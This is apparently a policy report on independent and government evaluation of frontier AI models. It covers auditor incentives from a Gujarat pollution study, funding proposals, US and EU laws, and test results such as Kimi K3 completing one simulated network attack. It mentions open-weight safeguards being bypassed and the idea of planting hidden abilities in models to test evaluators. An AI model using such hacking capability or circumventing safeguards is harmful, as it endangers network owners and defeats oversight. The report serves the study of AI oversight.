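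The audits were still unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably skipped some measurements. Many of the most reputable firms had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not audit accurately at a profit.

In 2009 the researchers and the regulator put 233 plants, chosen at random from a sample of 473, under a new system for two years. The other 240 stayed under the old one. Most of the plants were textile works. The new system differed in several ways:

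- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditors.
- The fee was fixed at 45,000 rupees, near the top of the market.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits, typically within about a week. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate third of auditors got 35,000 rupees, the middle third 40,000 and the most accurate third 52,500.

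The researchers also took independent measurements at plants under the old system, so they could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. According to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, 29% of reports under the old system falsely put pollution below the legal limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

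The readings for particulates (soot and dust) show how auditors had been shading their reports. This table gives the share of readings that fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| | Auditors' readings | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the particulate standard, but 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, 93 of every 100 plants received a clean report and 52 of those 93 were breaking the standard. A clean report therefore lowered the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%, so it was almost no evidence that a plant complied.

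The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its auditors, according to 3ie, the development research funder that supported the study.

#### Which change did the work

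The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee and repeat checks, because all the plants in the new system got them together. Any one of these might account for most of the improvement. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but its effect can't be isolated either, because all the auditors in the new system got it at once and had already been checked for a year. A reform that copied only the central payment could have a much smaller effect.

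Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more accurately at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors.

Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to reinforce each other, and a little algebra shows why. Let *g* be what an auditor gains from a lenient report, *p* the chance of a repeat check, *d* the chance that the check exposes the leniency, and *L* what the auditor then loses. Leniency does not pay if

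*p* × *d* × *L* > *g*.

If an auditor has a 20% chance of being checked, and a check exposes leniency half the time, the loss from being caught has to be more than ten times the gain from leniency to deter it. Random assignment reduces that gain because a grateful client can no longer rehire the auditor, so a modest penalty that might otherwise have no effect may be enough.

### From factories to AI models

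The Gujarat result applies more closely to commissioned misuse studies than the evidence from drug trials does, because a polluting plant, like an AI developer, hopes for a result below a threshold. The old system failed even though Gujarat's auditors had licences, qualifications and compulsory rotation, so lawmakers who plan to license AI evaluators and then let developers hire them risk the same failure.

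The effect would probably not be the same size in AI evaluation. Many Gujarati auditors were selling reports for less than the cost of the work, and nobody has shown anything comparable among the main AI evaluators. The experiment also left out the largest plants, which have to use engineering colleges and similar institutions as auditors. Duflo and colleagues suspect that misreporting is less severe at those plants, because their auditors are mostly non-profit and have more reputation to lose. METR and SecureBio resemble the colleges more than the small private firms.

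Repeat checks are also harder in AI. Two people who sample the same chimney within a week should get similar readings, but two teams that attack the same model may get different results because one is more skilled. If the second team finds a danger that the first missed, the first was wrong, whether through leniency or bad luck. Both teams may also be wrong when neither finds a danger.

One way to measure an evaluator's accuracy directly is to plant a problem and see whether the evaluator reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a version from economic theory, in which an owner secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought the equivalent for factories, encouraging some to pollute more, might be impractical. It is much easier with AI models, because somebody can train a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability into a model and hide it. Kalkar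 and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work as a proficiency test. An evaluator that found the planted ability in 16 of 20 models that had it would have an estimated detection rate of 80%, the figure assumed in this report's worked example. But 20 models are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. Across that range, under the example's other assumptions, the chance of danger after a clean result could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

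The plants cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. In the year before the experiment, it had temporarily cut off the water or electricity of almost 10% of plants. A second part of the experiment raised government inspections at randomly chosen plants from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Citations more than doubled, but costly penalties did not become significantly more common, and pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary analysis. Better evidence about an AI model may likewise change little unless somebody can use it to delay the release.

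### Who would hold the money

Kalkar and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for AI. They want a law requiring companies to pay a fee in advance into a common fund, on a sliding scale based on the expected amount and complexity of the work. The proposal is partly modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American auditors and is funded by compulsory fees, and on the fees drug companies pay towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials.

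A fund administrator would collect the fees, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in governing it. A separate body would decide which organisations qualify as independent verification organisations, meaning outside bodies with official approval to check AI systems against set criteria. An evaluation would then go through these steps:

1. Approved evaluators bid by submitting a plan that gives the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence they need.
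2. A committee with fixed terms rejects bids that fall short on expertise or security, and compares costs only among the rest. If several evaluators qualify, it rotates the work or chooses competitively.
3. The developer can object to the choice because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but cannot pick a replacement.
4. The evaluator gets its money in stages, for example on delivering the evidence and the final report. The amount does not depend on how many failures it finds.
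5. If the developer refuses access to something, it proposes an alternative, and an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
6. If the developer disputes the findings, a panel of other approved evaluators reviews them. Any disagreement that remains stays on the record.

In the second step a committee chooses the evaluator, whereas in Gujarat researchers chose by lottery. A committee can match a biology evaluator to a biology question, but it can also have favourites. A lottery among qualified bidders would have some of the advantages of both methods.

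Choosing evaluators by lottery would help even if their quality varied widely and none of them improved. Suppose three evaluators detect 90%, 80% and 40% of dangerous models, and the developer knows which is which. If the developer picks the weakest, the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result is about 14%, using the prior and false-alarm rate used throughout. With a lottery, the average detection rate is 70%, and that chance falls to 0.06 / 0.78, or about 8%.

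The fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeat studies and retesting, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. This may be the most useful part of the scheme for open-weight models. A repeat check on a factory can come after the audit because the regulator can still act on it, but a repeat check on an open-weight model has to finish before release. The reserve would therefore have to cover every serious case instead of a random fifth.

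Arbitration raises a similar problem of timing. If a developer can publish the weights while a dispute over access is pending, winning the dispute helps the evaluator little. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report that it had insufficient evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. But they treat findings as evidence for regulators, courts and buyers, who decide how to respond. For open weights, some authority would need the power to delay the release until the dispute is over.

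#### Voluntary and public versions

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, with an opt-in fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence, which is a reason to have private auditors do the technical work under government oversight.

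An opt-in fee would be easier to introduce than a compulsory one, and a developer that joined would give up its choice of auditor. But the developers with the most to hide could stay out. Some developers might also join for their hosted products and then leave before publishing weights. Buyers and journalists would notice if a prominent member left, so the better-known companies might feel some pressure to stay.

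Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the common fund, with input from industry and civil society. They cite as a precedent the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially managed. An independent manager would also help address the antitrust risk that competitors can face when they pool their money. Assessors would need strong internal security and a track record of attacking AI systems.

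Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is a voluntary arrangement of this kind. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the Board's first six years. The trust holds the contracts with Board members, so Meta cannot easily punish one of them for a particular decision. But the Board still relies on Meta for further money, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, so its members know that Meta will decide whether it continues.

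### Standards for evaluators

Two other proposals set conditions for good evaluations without changing how evaluators are paid. AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, lists minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues adopt its rule that individuals may not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member hold shares in it. They would also ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they assess, since American law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Neither rule addresses the evaluator's hope of being hired again.

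*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on what the company provides | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
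| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A label like this could stop a developer from presenting a light review as a deep one. It also shows how limited current audits are, because at the levels available now, auditors cannot rule out serious deception by the company. A level describes the evidence an auditor has, but gives little indication of whether the auditor had a reason to read it generously. The paper therefore also calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

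Its lead author, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for such audits. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, which may be true. But METR turns down money from employees of frontier developers, and AVERI has as much reason for caution as an auditor does, because it hopes to shape the rules for auditors.

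In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Brundage suggests that customers and insurers could force developers into audits even without a law, since large businesses may demand an audit before they buy and insurers may require one before they write a policy. An insurer is a promising client for an evaluator because it loses money if the evaluator is too lenient. But it cares only about losses it has to cover. Developers of open-weight models are usually unlikely to have to pay for harm done with downloaded copies, so their insurers have little reason to ask about it. Customers may also put less pressure on these developers, since many people who download the weights don't buy anything from them.

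### What the laws require

Several American states have passed laws on outside evaluators, and Congress has two proposals before it. The table follows Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of the rules as of October 2026 and adds the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Measure | Status | Who must be assessed | Who chooses or approves the evaluator | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
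| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | State approves organisations; client hires one | No set time |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody; auditors must register by 2029 | State keeps the register | No set time |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Volunteers | State approves up to five organisations | Pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers | No approving body named | Yearly from 2028 |
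| EU Code of Practice | In effect; companies choose whether to sign | Signatories' most capable models | The developer | Before release, with exceptions |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers | Federal government licenses organisations | Every six months |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers | Federal government licenses organisations | Every six months |

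California's law is the most explicit about money. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an approved organisation accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The organisation must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control. These rules are sensible, but they let the company choose its evaluator and hire a different one next time, as Gujarat's old system did.

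The newsletter fathomai, in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, describes the model behind independent verification laws as a competitive market of licensed organisations, which companies opt into for a trusted signal and legal clarity. Competition in this market could reward leniency, because developers may want lenient evaluations, while buyers in most markets want a good product. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that disliked one agency's rating of their securities could take them to another. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work on credit ratings in which more competition leads to worse information.

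Illinois requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. If officials and courts count an audit fee as a financial tie, a developer cannot simply hire its own auditor, and somebody will have to set up a fund to pay for audits. If they count only shares, loans and similar interests, the law will permit the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, except that the audit will be compulsory.

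The European code asks signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to running their own tests. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or if it searched early for evaluators and found none suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exemption brings back the problem of the rising baseline.

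#### What the public would see

California requires each approved organisation to report once a year to the state and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding sources that bear on its independence. If the organisation removes confidential material, it must describe the kind of material and explain why it was removed, and keep the original for five years. These reports would help people judge an evaluator, but they do not have to include the findings about any particular model, so a developer and its evaluator could agree to keep a bad result private. The companion law, AB 1405, adds standards of transparency and integrity for registered auditors, according to CIO Dive.

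Under the European code, the full report on a model goes to the EU's AI Office, and the company publishes a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by requiring a public statement for every evaluation, covering what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits, so that a developer could not hide the existence of a study. The company and the oversight body would get the full report.

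#### Before the release or once a year

Of these measures, only the European code ties outside evaluation to the release of a model, and only for companies that sign it. The audits in Illinois and in the two federal proposals take place at fixed intervals. According to a count that Kalkar and colleagues cite, leading developers release a model about every two months. At that rate, a company would release about six models between yearly audits and about three between half-yearly ones.

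That delay is tolerable for hosted models but not for open-weight models. A yearly audit can still check whether the company tested its earlier releases properly and followed its own rules, which may make it more careful with the next one.

Lawmakers could fix this by adding a requirement for a review before a developer publishes the weights of any model above a stated capability. The yearly audit could cover everything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends reviews triggered by events such as new releases, alongside the periodic ones. Kalkar and colleagues already include whether potential harm can be reversed among the criteria for deciding which systems need independent verification.

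Their scheme would need some adjustment for models whose weights are published. It ties each finding to a defined service with known users, permitted uses and safeguards, which suits a hospital's chatbot. A developer that publishes weights cannot know who will use them or for what, so an evaluator would have to define the scope by what a capable attacker could do with the model.

### Objections and replies

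Critics of compulsory evaluation point out that too few people can do it. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. Assigning evaluators by lottery helps little if only two organisations can fine-tune a frontier model for biology and one of them has a conflict of interest. But the present arrangement is partly responsible for the shortage. Gujarat's best auditors had left a market that did not pay for accuracy, and when the new system offered a decent fixed fee, more auditors volunteered than it needed. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for training and for new evaluators, and would let specialists combine under one lead organisation. In the meantime, an administrator could start with the few releases that matter most.

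A fund would not change what evaluators believe. Many of them know the developers' staff socially and share their ideas about which risks matter, and Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could become an ideological "monoculture". Evaluators with the same background may overlook the same dangers however they are paid. An administrator could assign the repeat study to a team with a different background, which a developer has little reason to do. For example, it could pair a group from AI safety research with one from a public health laboratory or a commercial security firm. The two would sometimes disagree about what counts as dangerous, so the administrator would need to decide in advance how to handle disagreements.

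A more serious danger is that developers could capture the fund. A developer that wants lenient evaluations now has to influence each evaluator separately, but with a common fund it could influence the one office that assigns and pays them all. The money would come from a handful of rich companies with strong reasons to lobby over the fund's budget, its rules and the people who run it. California's law requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, who have useful knowledge but also an interest in easy standards. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this influence with compulsory advance payment, a published yearly audit of the fund, and a public body to approve its budget. Random assignment from a published list would help more, because a lobbyist has less to gain from influencing an official who cannot choose the evaluator. Companies could still try to influence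 who gets onto the list.

Support from the regulated industry also matters. According to 3ie, courts in Gujarat had overseen pollution control for years, citizens had campaigned, and industry and auditors agreed that the old system was not working. Leading AI developers and the US government have so far backed a voluntary approach, which Kalkar and colleagues expect to weaken verification.

Small developers of open-weight models have a fair complaint about cost. In an invented example, a thorough study that costs $2 million would equal 0.4% of the training cost of a $500 million model, but half that of a $4 million model. A flat fee could mean that only a few large companies release open-weight models, depriving researchers of models they can inspect. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act avoid this problem by covering only large developers, and a sliding scale would reduce the burden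 further. But a developer's size is a poor guide to danger once weights are public, since a small company can retrain a large company's model and publish the result. A better rule would base testing requirements on what a model can do and use large companies' fees to pay for the tests. American states would still have trouble enforcing the rule against developers abroad, including those in China who publish the leading open-weight models.

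The reform in Gujarat added modest costs of about $400 per plant each year for proper audits and $180 for the repeat checks. Duflo and colleagues roughly valued the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, but their estimates were too uncertain to show that the reform was worthwhile overall, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

The last objection is that official approval may make people trust a weak study more than they should. Legal rewards for being assessed increase this danger. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the injured person could show otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The developer could then have expected to bear less of the harm, so it would have had less reason to want a strict study. California dropped the presumption. Under the final law,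 an audit is relevant in court but not conclusive, and the state declares that it does not endorse any model. Connecticut's pilot still offers assessed companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

The Great American AI Act would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. This might persuade more organisations to take on risky work, but careless evaluators would also have less to lose. The government would therefore have to deter carelessness with repeat checks and a real prospect of losing the licence.

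## Testing by governments

A common fund would stop developers from choosing and paying their evaluators. A government can do the same by testing models with its own staff. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been building a testing team since November 2023. The US has a smaller counterpart inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, also gained a role in testing in 2026. The European Commission can demand access to models under EU law.

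These arrangements differ on the four points at which a developer can influence a study:

| | Money | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Public, about $80 million a year | Misuse, autonomy, safeguards, effects on society | Developer's consent before release | Some results |
| US centre | Public, $10 million a year | Capabilities, safeguards and the state of international competition | Developer's consent before release | Recently, results for Chinese models |
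| NSA process | Public | Hacking ability | Developer's consent, for up to 30 days | Classified |
| European Commission | Public | Compliance with the law, and large-scale risks | Compulsory | No duty to publish |

### Two institutes that depend on consent

Neither institute can make a developer hand over an unreleased model. In the United States, leading companies agreed under President Biden to share details of their models voluntarily. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), President Trump asked companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. The article contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers run the crash tests themselves, publish the data and set national standards.

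UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, explains its testing methods. AISI chose its own subjects, giving priority to risks with the greatest potential for harm and to areas where a government has special expertise. Its methods include automated questions, tasks that a model carries out as an agent, attacks by human experts, and uplift trials. AISI arranges them in three tiers and moves to a more intensive tier when the results of a less intensive one are worrying. The first tier is automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. The second adds some manual work and takes another one to two weeks. The third, with full expert attacks and sometimes an uplift trial, can take several weeks.

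Screening models with automated tests first saves time, but a danger those tests miss may never reach the experts. If the first tier flags 60% of dangerous models and the later tiers catch 95% of those, the process catches only 57% overall. UK AISI acknowledges this problem and considers it an open question how far a cheap test can replace an expensive one.

The US centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. If five leading developers each released a model every two months, the centre would have about $330,000 for each of the year's 30 models, even if it spent nothing on anything else. That is about a sixth of the $2 million that the thorough study cost in an earlier invented example.

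Public money brings a different kind of dependence. Two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reports that some critics fear the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. OpenAI, which the centre may test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The advice is reasonable, but it shows that industry can have a say in a public tester's budget.

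The centre has also become less open. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. NIST's list of the centre's releases from the same months includes new guidance and several assessments of Chinese models, but the public no longer seems to have access to its findings on American models.

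### Executive Order 14409 and the classified threshold

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process for models with advanced hacking ability:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
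2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

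All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. The order does not name the US centre, although the agencies in charge must consult the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST.

The time limit shrank to 30 days during drafting. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The 30-day limit is a maximum, whereas the European code treats a similar period, 20 business days, as an appropriate minimum. If government testers worked through AISI's tiers in order, the first two could take 28 of the 30 days. An eight-week trial like the one with biology novices would have fitted into 90 days but not into 30.

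The White House completed its voluntary AI testing framework by the August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests of frontier models' offensive abilities before wider release. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government did not disclose the document, its measures or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

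The government has good reason to keep the hacking tasks secret, but it could publish which models it tested and whether each one crossed the threshold. For now, a developer can keep a bad NSA result quiet as easily as a bad private study.

Mingyan Liu makes a related criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that the Department of Defense bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. They already have secure premises and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' fees. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres depend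 on the Department of Defense for money, however, so they would be better placed to correct the NSA's technical errors than to resist political pressure.

The order suits hosted models that a company opens gradually to selected customers. It does not mention open weights, and it sets no minimum time between early access for partners and publication. It also covers only hacking, so a developer about to publish weights would learn nothing from the process about biological misuse or fraud.

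#### When the government used force

The US government can restrict a model. Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). It could do that because the models ran on servers it controlled, but it could not have disabled downloaded copies.

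### The dispute over British access

In September 2026 the US administration reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to delay giving Britain's AISI access to new models until an American review was complete. *США попросили OpenAI и Anthropic отложить доступ Британии к новым моделям ИИ* (2026), a Russian news item from INFOX.ru, attributes the original report to Politico.

The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). This is a serious reason if a model can find unknown flaws in software that the government uses. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports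 that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for the second time in a month.

The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented.

The episode shows a weakness in relying on another country's institute. AISI takes no fees from developers and has the larger budget, but it still needs the company's consent, and the company must stay on good terms with its own government. Sixteen days passed between the reports of the request and its withdrawal. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only eleven days after it began hosting the model, so a dispute of that length can outlast the period in which a test could affect a release.

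### The European Commission's power

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act, or to investigate risks on a European scale. It can demand access to the model through an ordinary interface or other technical means, including the source code. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a developer that refuses access can be fined, from August 2026, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

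This gives the Commission a much stronger position on access than either institute has. But it is a power to investigate, and a developer can release a model without waiting for an evaluation. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That could end a hosted model's use in Europe. For an open-weight model, it could stop the developer from offering further downloads, which would be of limited use once other sites had copies.

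### Testing weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can test the model without the developer's permission. Its staff can run the model on their own computers, fine-tune it and repeat experiments as often as the budget allows. The developer cannot set the scope, cut the study short or edit the report. In these respects, such testing is more independent than any commissioned study, but the results come too late to inform the decision to release the weights, which cannot be reversed.

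Government test results can come out weeks after a model's release, as the US centre's work on Chinese models shows. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST posted its summary on 17 July. The centre judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, and rated its hacking ability on a level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

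That assessment also covered safeguards, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist tricks in prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. That is useful to a company offering the model to customers, but NIST (2026) notes that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

These tests can still help people who had no part in the release decision. Defenders learn what attackers now have, and other developers learn what a similar release would add. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier, which gives a rough idea of how long defenders had to prepare with better closed models.

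#### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and the US centre tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the model's weights. On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot opened hosted access, they published a preliminary assessment that covered only hacking.

CAISI (2026) describes two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. The most serious outcome is that the target runs code of the attacker's choice. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

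| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws on which the model could run its own code, of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly less capable at hacking than the leading models but more capable than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for hacking in June. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The one complete attack showed that it could break into small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a real network with either.

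One success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. But even a low rate may be enough for someone who has the weights. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who made 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success. On a real network, failed attempts might alert somebody, though an attacker could spread them across many small targets.

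Because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, the institutes could run only some tests, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. AISI had warned that models' performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge the others. The comparison also relied on American developers, because the institutes tested closed US models with safeguards switched off, which outsiders normally can't do without the company's help.

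The assessment came out four days before Moonshot released the weights, on schedule. The institutes had no authority to delay the release, and Moonshot had not promised to wait for their findings. Z.ai handled its next model, GLM-5.3, somewhat differently in August by staging the release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks but held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners it had vetted. However, Z.ai chose those partners itself, and two weeks is half the time the European code considers appropriate.

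The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Despite this gap, AISI warned that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

#### Whether the tests serve national rivalry

The US centre's evaluations of Chinese models are open to the criticism that they serve American competition with China, and the centre's instructions lend support to this. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and NIST lists the state of international AI competition and the risk of "malign foreign influence" among the centre's other subjects. After the Kimi K3 assessment, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the centre, posted that the assessment showed the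 United States was still in the lead. At about the same time, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training its own model on the output of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation.

Since the centre was renamed CAISI in June 2025, every model named on NIST's list of the centre's releases has been Chinese. The list includes no American open-weight models, such as gpt-oss or Inkling, although testing them would require no more permission than testing GLM-5.2. It therefore doesn't help readers judge whether an American company was right to publish its model's weights.

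A government with this motive would like to find that foreign models are less capable and less safe than its own. Underestimating their capabilities would be the more harmful mistake, because defenders might prepare too slowly. But an American developer that compared its release with an underrated Chinese model would overstate the risk its own release added.

There is no evidence that the centre distorted its results for Kimi K3. It worked with a British institute that has less reason to promote American companies, described the findings as preliminary, and published its methods and their limits. It also reported the complete attack on the simulated network, a result that was not reassuring. The clearer problem is that the public gets this kind of detail only about models from one country's developers.

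### A government test as a condition of release

Lawmakers could require a developer to pass a government test before it publishes weights above a stated level of capability. The worked example gives a rough idea of the effect. Of the 760 models that got a clean result from the developer's own study, 40 were dangerous. A government test of the same quality, with errors independent of the study's, would stop 32 of those 40, but also 72 of the 720 harmless models. Of the 656 models that passed both, about 1.2% would be dangerous, compared with about 5% of those that passed the developer's study alone.

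Counting only the releases it blocked, the requirement would be worthwhile if

*H* > (72 / 32) × *B* = 2.25 × *B*,

where *H* is the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *B* the benefit of releasing a harmless one. Delay raises the bar. Suppose a month's wait costs 5% of a harmless release's benefit. The 648 harmless models that passed would then lose as much as about 32 blocked releases would, and *H* would have to be more than 3.3 times *B*. For a capability that could contribute to mass casualties, that is still a low bar.

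The calculation depends heavily on the government finding problems that the developer missed. If its testers used the same public benchmarks as the developer, they might stop only eight of the 40 dangerous models. If the number of false alarms stayed the same, *H* would have to be more than 13 times *B*.

UK AISI argues that state-backed evaluators can draw on national security information that others lack, and that detailed work on how an attack might happen often requires highly sensitive information about the people who might attempt it. A private evaluator may know how well a model answers questions about pathogens, while an intelligence agency may also know which groups are looking for help and at which step they fail.

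The other major advantage is the power to stop a release, which METR lacked for gpt-oss and the two institutes lacked for Kimi K3.

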